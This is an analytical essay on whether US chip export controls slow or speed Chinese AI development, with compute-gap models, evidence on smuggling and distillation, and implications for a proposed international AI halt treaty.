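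The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between the leading closed models of March (157) and April (162 and 165). They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, and that the gap had "broadly held".

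The measured gap depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of models. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI suggests that makers of open models tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind. The 17-benchmark analysis and Raschka's list also show different trends. The analysis found the gap smallest around the release of R1, which has the longest lag of the three Chinese models in Raschka's list.

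The true gap is probably larger than the measured one because of unreleased models. If American companies keep their best systems private for three months longer than Chinese companies do, a measured gap of three months means a true gap of six. Comparing open models with closed ones could also overstate the gap, because it misses China's closed models. In April 2026 that would have made little difference. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150 on Epoch AI's general index, and the open Kimi K2.6, released the same day, scored 152.

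A model can also lag far behind the frontier for reasons other than a shortage of chips. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though American controls do not stop Amazon from buying chips.

### What a small gap can and cannot tell us

According to Epoch AI, the average gap between Chinese models and the world frontier has grown slightly since 2022, from three months to four, so denial has not led China to catch up. Denial may still have helped or hurt China, because without it the gap could have widened more or closed.

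A follower can also stay close with much less compute and no extra effort, because the compute needed for a given result falls as methods improve. Let *G* be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and *r* the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. If both sides use the same methods, the follower can match the leader's result after *t* years, where r^t = G. So

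t = ln G / ln r

If *r* is 6, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute trails by one year. Halving the developer's compute to a twelfth of the leader's increases the lag by less than five months, to 16.6 months.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven. With *r* at 6, China should be 13 months behind, far more than the measured gap in general ability. National totals probably exaggerate the difference in compute between individual models, because several leading American developers share their country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. But Chinese developers also had help from American chips obtained before or outside the controls, American models they could learn from, and published methods.

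### American chips, bought, smuggled and rented

Chinese firms can keep using the chips they bought before a ban. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), developers have kept using earlier generations of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. Chinese firms could buy the H800 until the October 2023 rules. The last H800s they bought would therefore remain useful for frontier work until about 2027, so Chinese models from 2025 and 2026 are an early and incomplete test of the ban.

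Chinese firms have also obtained chips that the controls were meant to deny them. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios made the accusation in a post on X, and "likely" leaves room for doubt. But the minutes in which DeepSeek's founder mentions "noncompliant chips" also suggest that Chinese firms have obtained restricted chips. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

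Renting Nvidia chips was simpler than importing them, because until November 2026 a Chinese company could train a model on chips in a foreign data centre. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents its training compute and gives priority to overseas providers. Alibaba reportedly had another company operate Nvidia chips for it at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

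A good Chinese model trained on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips is evidence that the controls leaked, not that denial made Chinese developers better. If Kratsios is right, Kimi K3, one of the models most often cited against the controls, depended on hardware that the controls were supposed to keep from China.

### Distillation and published methods

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves the developer much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. It also saves compute, because the stronger model runs on chips in the American company's data centres.

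Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. According to 佘, Moonshot had attributed K3's gains to its own architecture, including a new training algorithm and a more efficient way for the model to keep track of long texts. Both accounts could be true, because a company can design a better architecture and also train it on answers from another company's model.

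After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers released only small, fast models for more than two months in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Some observers took this as proof that the developers had depended on distillation. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers a clear counterexample. Neither inference is very strong, because major models come out at irregular intervals and Moonshot may have collected answers before the defences improved. The evidence from Z.AI is more direct. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release, and a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

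Sources also disagree about how far distillation can take a follower. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and gave the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as an example. Even so, a developer that learns mainly from American models depends on Americans to keep improving them, so distillation can shorten its lag behind the frontier but is a poor way to take the lead.

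Followers also learn from published research and demonstrations, which they can use without evading any controls. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept most of its method secret, but other developers now knew that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way, 130 days after that preview, and published its own method.

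### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek's efficiency is the gain most likely to have been caused by denial. Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to other chips to comply with the 2022 rules. The H800 does the kind of arithmetic used in AI about as fast as the unrestricted H100, but it exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. A large model has to be spread over many chips, so slow connections can leave them idle until data arrives.

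DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, describes a training run on 2,048 H800s that took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. Three methods account for much of the saving:

- **Using only part of the model at a time.** V3 has 671 billion parameters (another word for weights), divided into many "experts". For each token, a word or piece of a word, it uses only 37 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. With every parameter active, it would have been 18 times as much.
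- **Less precise numbers.** DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves memory and can nearly double the speed. It kept higher precision for the steps where rounding errors would do harm.
- **Hiding the slow connections.** DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips calculated while data was in transit, and sent each token to experts on at most four servers. It also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic.

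Scarcity probably explains much of the third method, because slow connections were the H800's main defect. But the method mostly recovered what Nvidia had removed, and it used 15 percent of each chip's processing units. A developer with H100s would have had less need for it. The other two methods existed before DeepSeek adopted them. Google researchers had published large models made of experts years earlier, the French company Mistral released one in December 2023, and Nvidia had built 8-bit arithmetic into the whole Hopper generation.

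Epoch AI's data let us compare DeepSeek's gains with those of a company that could buy any chip it wanted:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 146 |
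| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |

DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 with less than a sixth of its training compute. But OpenAI, which faced no export controls, also beat GPT-4 by 15 points with gpt-oss-120b, using less than a quarter of the compute. The two Chinese models from 2025 used about as much compute as gpt-oss-120b and scored 1 and 5 points higher, which is well within the margin of error. Chinese developers may have a small advantage in efficiency, which scarcity could explain, but so could tuning to public tests. The comparison is also imperfect because both the Chinese models and gpt-oss-120b could have learned from larger models, whose training compute the table leaves out.

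GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released on 23 November 2026, may be a newer case of scarce compute leading to a more efficient model. Z.AI says that a new design lets this model, built on one with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. The company had planned to release a model of about three trillion parameters that month, so it had a strong reason to get more out of a smaller one. Z.AI must have begun the design before the remote-access rule of 19 November, but Chinese developers had already been short of compute for years. If well-supplied laboratories have nothing similar, GLM-5.4 would be better evidence of scarcity's effect than DeepSeek-V3 is.

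### Rhodium Group's compute scenarios

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats chips as a means to an end and describes the immediate aim of the controls as widening the American lead in compute. In its December 2026 scenarios, Rhodium Group estimates how wide that lead could become by dividing all AI compute installed in the United States by all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

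In the first scenario, Washington bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the big American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200. Enforcement doubles the ratio for 2027 from 6 to 12. By 2030 the result depends as much on how fast China's own chip production grows:

| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chips | 2030, fast growth |
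|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | peak of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These ratios are lower than some others because they count the whole stock of chips, including older Nvidia chips and rented ones. Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that the United States would get 31 times as much *new* compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports and no chips were smuggled.

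If American compute in 2030 is 100 in every case, Chinese firms have about 20 under bargaining if China's chip production grows slowly and 33 if it grows fast. Under strict enforcement, they have about 6 with slow growth and 20 with fast growth. Fast domestic growth adds about 14 points under either policy, and so does ending strict enforcement. Strict enforcement would therefore have to cause the whole difference between Rhodium's two growth paths for Chinese firms to have as much compute in 2030 as they would under bargaining with slow growth. Even then, they would have had less compute in the years before.

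Fast growth would also be hard for China to achieve. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI compute the world adds each year has been growing about 2.5-fold annually. If America's total stock grew 2.5-fold a year from 2027 to 2030, China's would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year to cut the American lead from 12 times to 5 times. In the slow case, China's stock would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Under strict enforcement, nearly all of the growth would have to come from Chinese factories, which are short of good processors and memory. CFR projected that Huawei's total output of computing power would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027, which would fit the slow case. Huawei has since brought forward its next training chip, so that projection may be too low.

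Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely waver between the two scenarios, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance.

### The remote-access rule as a test

The rule of 19 November 2026 offers a better test than most earlier controls because it threatens access to overseas data centres, which had provided roughly 30 percent of Chinese developers' compute. If Chinese firms lost all of that supply and replaced none of it, a ratio of 6 would rise to 8.6. The ratio would reach 12 only if they lost half their compute, which is why Rhodium's strict scenario also requires action on smuggling and the H200.

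Some Chinese customers seem to have left already. The Business Times reported that the hourly price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's leading chips, fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, and that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

Moonshot is among the most exposed companies. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all overseas compute. Faisal writes that its next major model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. The sources are anonymous, and a company that wants Washington to relent or investors to be patient could exaggerate the damage. The forecast also assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule requires licences, and companies may get around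 it as they did earlier rules.

A longer interval between releases would widen the gap even if each new model started no further behind. Suppose every major Kimi model comes out two months behind the frontier, and the lag then grows by one month every month until the next release. With six months between releases, Moonshot is five months behind on average and eight at worst. With twelve months, it is eight months behind on average and fourteen at worst. The gap for China as a whole would grow less, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

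Comparing companies would be more informative than watching the overall gap. Moonshot depends heavily on foreign data centres, while DeepSeek plans to install a large number of Huawei chips. If Moonshot's releases slow down much more than DeepSeek's during 2027, the loss of compute is the most likely reason. The comparison would understate the damage if Moonshot sought compute in China and drove up prices for DeepSeek. American safeguards against distillation also tightened at about the same time as the rule, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, so lost chips can't explain all of its delay.

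Longer intervals and a wider gap on private tests would favour the view that denial slows Chinese AI. A gap that stayed at three or four months would favour neither side until we knew how much compute Chinese firms had lost. If they kept renting compute through intermediaries, the rule would have failed to restrict them and would not have stimulated anything. If they lost a third of their compute and still kept pace, that would be the best evidence so far that extra effort and better methods can make up for missing chips.

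Denial would speed up Chinese AI only if Chinese developers closed the gap faster than before, with models trained mainly on domestic chips or with methods that well-supplied laboratories had not found. Someone who expects this could accept a slowdown in 2027 and look for the benefit later, because new chip factories take years to build. But by Rhodium's figures, even fast growth in Chinese chips would leave a ratio of 5 in 2030 under strict enforcement, so the benefit would have to be larger than in Rhodium's optimistic case or come after 2030.

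## What the distinction implies for pressure to join an AI halt

If denial speeds up Chinese AI only after 2030, the gain may come too late to matter in today's race. But it could matter a great deal to an AI halt, which some advocates want to last for decades, because a state that refused to join would have all that time to turn extra effort into results.

### How a halt would treat states that stay out

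The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, regards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would train no model with more than 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. They would also move nearly all their AI chips into monitored data centres and ban research that leads toward superintelligence.

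A halt in only some countries would not last long, by their estimates. An American pause alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and an American-Chinese pause without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The draft therefore extends technology denial to every state that stays out:

| | Members | States outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval is the default | Refusal is the default |
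| Tools for making AI chips | Every member of the Executive Council must agree | Refusal is the default |
| Other advanced chips and tools | No restriction | Only with authorisation |
| Renting AI chips in member states | Under monitoring | Under monitoring, with a ban as an option |

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, says members could also apply pressure by banning imports of AI services from outside the coalition. Any state that credibly moved toward superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or disabling of its hardware. A member that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and would face the same measures if it then raced toward superintelligence.

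Joining would end most of this pressure. Scher and colleagues count the freedom to own and make chips as an incentive to join, and they would add access to the coalition's computing clusters and financial help for poorer countries. But a new member could not count on getting chipmaking tools. A chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing chips after its owner leaves the treaty. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, so either could veto a sale of tools to the other.

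### Amodei's case for slowing China too

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development but not halt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. His first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), argued that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

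His plan is to hold AI safety talks with China while keeping export controls in place. According to Rhodium Group, the reasoning is that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down at the same time.

Whether the United States can slow down alone and still arrive first depends partly on the size of its lead. Suppose the United States is 24 months from a critical level of AI capability at its normal pace, and China is four months behind. To gain a year, American companies spread 24 months of progress over 36. China needs 28 months of progress, so at its normal pace it would arrive eight months before the United States. It would arrive after the United States only if its pace fell by more than 22 percent. With an American lead of 24 months, China would need 48 months of progress, so the United States could take the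 extra year and still arrive first, even if China didn't slow down.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that export controls could create a margin for safety work, giving the example of a country two years ahead that might spend six months of its lead on safety. The measured gap between American and Chinese models is far smaller than two years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei considers the American advantage large enough for reasonable precautions and supports three bills to tighten the controls. His claim about the American advantage fits compute better than it fits models.

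The arithmetic also treats China's pace as independent of America's. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals are closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. If distillation matters that much, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less to learn from. The United States would then need less technology denial to stay ahead than the example suggests.

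Jensen Huang objects that tighter controls hasten Chinese self-reliance. He and Amodei could both be right, because self-reliance that comes after the critical level would not harm Amodei's plan. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China would still trail in producing frontier chips in quantity for several years, and that the critical period would very likely fall within that time. If Amodei is wrong about the timing, Huang's objection becomes much stronger. Both men had a commercial interest in their positions, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Huang's company wanted to sell chips to China.

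### When the coalition's frontier stands still

In a race, denial can protect the leader by widening its lead. Under a halt, the leader stops, so an outsider that keeps going will eventually pass it.

The invented country described at the start scored 100, gained 10 points a year under denial and still fell further behind. If the frontier had stopped at 110, the country would have passed it after one year under denial, or after about nine months without denial, at 13 points a year.

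Once that happens, the gap no longer protects the coalition, and its safety depends on when the outsider reaches a dangerous level. If that level is 150 and the outsider's pace doesn't change, the outsider gets there after 5 years with denial and about 3.8 years without it. Denial delays the danger by roughly 14 months, even though it couldn't preserve the coalition's lead.

An outsider's pace may well change, however. Let a "normal year" be the progress it would make in a year without denial. Suppose denial halves its pace for three years, so that it makes only 1.5 normal years of progress. Extra effort then raises its pace to 1.5 times normal. If a dangerous level is *D* normal years away, and *D* is at least 1.5, the outsider reaches it after

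t = 3 + (D − 1.5) / 1.5

years. The last column shows what happens if the pace only returns to normal after the three slow years:

| Distance to the level (normal years) | Years to reach it with the later speed-up | Years without the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 9.5 |

With the speed-up, if an AI capability level is four years away at the rival's normal pace, denial delays it by about eight months. If the level is eight years away, denial brings it forward by about eight months, and at six years denial doesn't change the arrival date. A coalition that considered four and eight years equally likely would expect no net gain in time.

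The speed-up is an assumption. No evidence from China shows AI capability growing 1.5 times as fast as it would have without the controls. The 49 percent rise in research spending after the 2007 rule measures effort at individual firms, so it isn't evidence of faster AI progress. Without the speed-up, there is no crossover, and denial delays every level in the table by 1.5 years. The initial halving is also an assumption. Chinese models have stayed about as close to the frontier as before, though with much help from American chips.

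The crossover is also sensitive to the size of the speed-up. If the outsider moves at *s* times its normal pace for *T* years and at *g* times afterward, the crossover is at

D = T × (g − s) / (g − 1)

If *s* is 0.5 and *T* is 3, the crossover comes at 18 normal years when the later pace is 1.1 times normal, at 10.5 when the pace is 1.2 times normal, and at 4.5 when the pace is double. No speed-up can bring the crossover below three normal years, because without denial the outsider would have reached any lower level during the three slow years.

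The faster pace must also last. In the main example, the outsider loses 1.5 normal years and then regains half a normal year each year, so it needs three years of faster progress to break even. A burst of emergency spending that fades after two years would leave it six months behind where it would have been.

Denial therefore makes most sense for a coalition that thinks the danger is close. If the danger is 15 or 20 years away, the coalition has to worry much more about the chip industry an outsider might build in the meantime. It could also try to keep the outsider slow for longer. Holding the outsider to half pace for six years instead of three would move the crossover from six normal years to 12.

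### Less to copy, but less compute needed

A halt would change an outsider's pace even without denial. An outsider that had caught up with the halt's participants would have no stronger models to distil and little new research to read, so it would have to make its own discoveries.

Suppose this slows an outsider at the frontier to 0.6 times its old pace. A level that was four years away at the old pace would then take 6.7 years to reach, even without denial, which is a longer delay than in any row of the table. If followers depend that much on leaders, the halt itself may slow an outsider more than the loss of chips does. But the coalition's existing models would still be in use, and an outsider that started well behind could distil them or steal their weights to catch up quickly to the level at which the coalition had stopped.

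Better methods work in the outsider's favour, because they reduce the compute it needs. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Imagine that a dangerous system needs 100 times as much compute as the outsider has, and that its supply stays constant. The formula for a follower's lag then gives a wait of ln 100 / ln *r* years, where *r* is again the yearly fall in the compute needed:

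| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait | Extra wait if denial halves the outsider's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5 months |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8 months |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 21 months |

Halving the outsider's compute lengthens the wait by only a few months if methods improve quickly, but by more than a year and a half if they improve slowly. Chip denial therefore causes a much longer delay if research also slows, which is the purpose of the draft's research ban. If smuggling doubles the outsider's original chip supply, the wait shortens by the number of months in the last column.

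The coalition can't ban research in a state outside it, though it can forbid its own citizens to help. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that, at the extreme, an outsider's better algorithms could cancel the coalition's compute advantage, but expects that a state with few chips would need many years to do this. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. They worry that another such jump would come with little warning.

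Falling compute requirements also weaken any limit on training operations, because models trained with 10^24 operations become more capable with each year's advances. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers limits based on what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would also prefer such limits, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft lets the coalition's technical body lower the operations limit for 30 days in an emergency without the council's approval.

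### Effort that outlasts the pressure

Extra effort could make a state harder to bring into an agreement, even if that effort never produced dangerous AI. Let *V* be the value a government puts on staying out, *W* the value it puts on joining, and *d* the harm that denial does to outsiders. The government joins if *W* is greater than *V* − *d*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *W* is 80 and *d* is 30. Staying out under denial is worth 70, so the government joins. But if it first waits five years and builds its own chip industry, *d* may fall to 10. Staying out is then worth 90, so the government refuses. Its AI may be no better than it would have been without denial, but the coalition has lost much of its leverage.

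A new chip industry also gives some companies a reason to oppose joining a halt. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects AI firms outside the coalition to lobby against joining, because they avoid the coalition's safety costs and hope for large profits from getting closer to superintelligence. Chipmakers might lobby too, since a company that gained its home market when foreign chips disappeared would lose some of that market if membership brought them back.

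Beijing's handling of the H200 shows that a government may turn down technology it once wanted. A state that has spent years paying for substitutes might likewise be less tempted by supervised access to the coalition's compute. Officials who had defended that spending as necessary for independence would find the offer awkward to accept.

A domestic chip industry can also make joining more attractive, because membership would protect a state's factories from sabotage and let them sell chips to the whole coalition. In the example, that would raise *W*. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the factories could compete with foreign ones. Chipmakers that needed protection from foreign competition would have the most to lose from membership.

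Technology denial can also make a halt harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could track new AI chips because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the most advanced tools. A state that had replaced those suppliers under denial would have a second supply chain, with its own toolmakers and undeclared stocks. Even if it later joined the halt, inspectors would find it harder to establish how many chips it had made. Scher and colleagues warn that these supply bottlenecks are more likely to ease the longer an agreement waits. American controls are helping to ease them in China now, whatever their effect on the pace of Chinese AI.

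### How far the chip-control evidence carries over

Washington never made its chip controls conditional on joining a treaty, so China could not end them by complying with one. If the coalition denies a state chips whether or not it joins, staying out is worth *V* − *d* and joining is worth *W* − *d*. Denial lowers both values equally, so it hurts the state without giving it any reason to join. With the first set of numbers, staying out is worth 70 and joining is worth 50.

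Amodei's plan has some of this weakness, because he wants China to cooperate while the controls remain. China's commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China yet openly seeks to widen the American lead. Public protests are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private talks, and the ministry was responding to a company executive rather than to American policy. Still, Amodei's plan does differ on this point from MIRI's, in which members regain access to chips.

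Denial should provoke less effort if a government believes it can regain its supplies by joining the halt, since it then has less reason to replace them. Conditional denial may therefore provoke less effort than the chip controls did in China. But a government that had watched Washington reverse itself on the H20 might doubt that any promise of access would last. The threat of sabotage could also provoke more effort than those controls did, and more secrecy.

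The states under pressure would probably be different too. China belongs to the coalition in MIRI's draft, so the outsiders would mostly have smaller home markets, fewer engineers and no large rival supplier to turn to. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI chips if China, the United States and their close allies were all in the coalition. China's progress in localisation is therefore a poor guide to what such a state could achieve. It would be a much better guide if China stayed out, but Scher and colleagues do not consider an agreement viable without China.

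The chip controls were also leaky, and a coalition that tracked every new chip would presumably let fewer through. The initial slowdown would then be greater than any seen in China, but the need for domestic substitutes would be greater too. We can't tell from leaky controls which effect would matter more in the long run.

Advance preparation, like that of Yangtze Memory and Huawei, is the part of China's experience most likely to recur. Governments would negotiate a halt at least partly in public, giving hesitant states time to stockpile chips and look for substitutes. A coalition could prevent this by stopping sales during the talks, but those states would then face denial before they had a treaty to join, much as China has.
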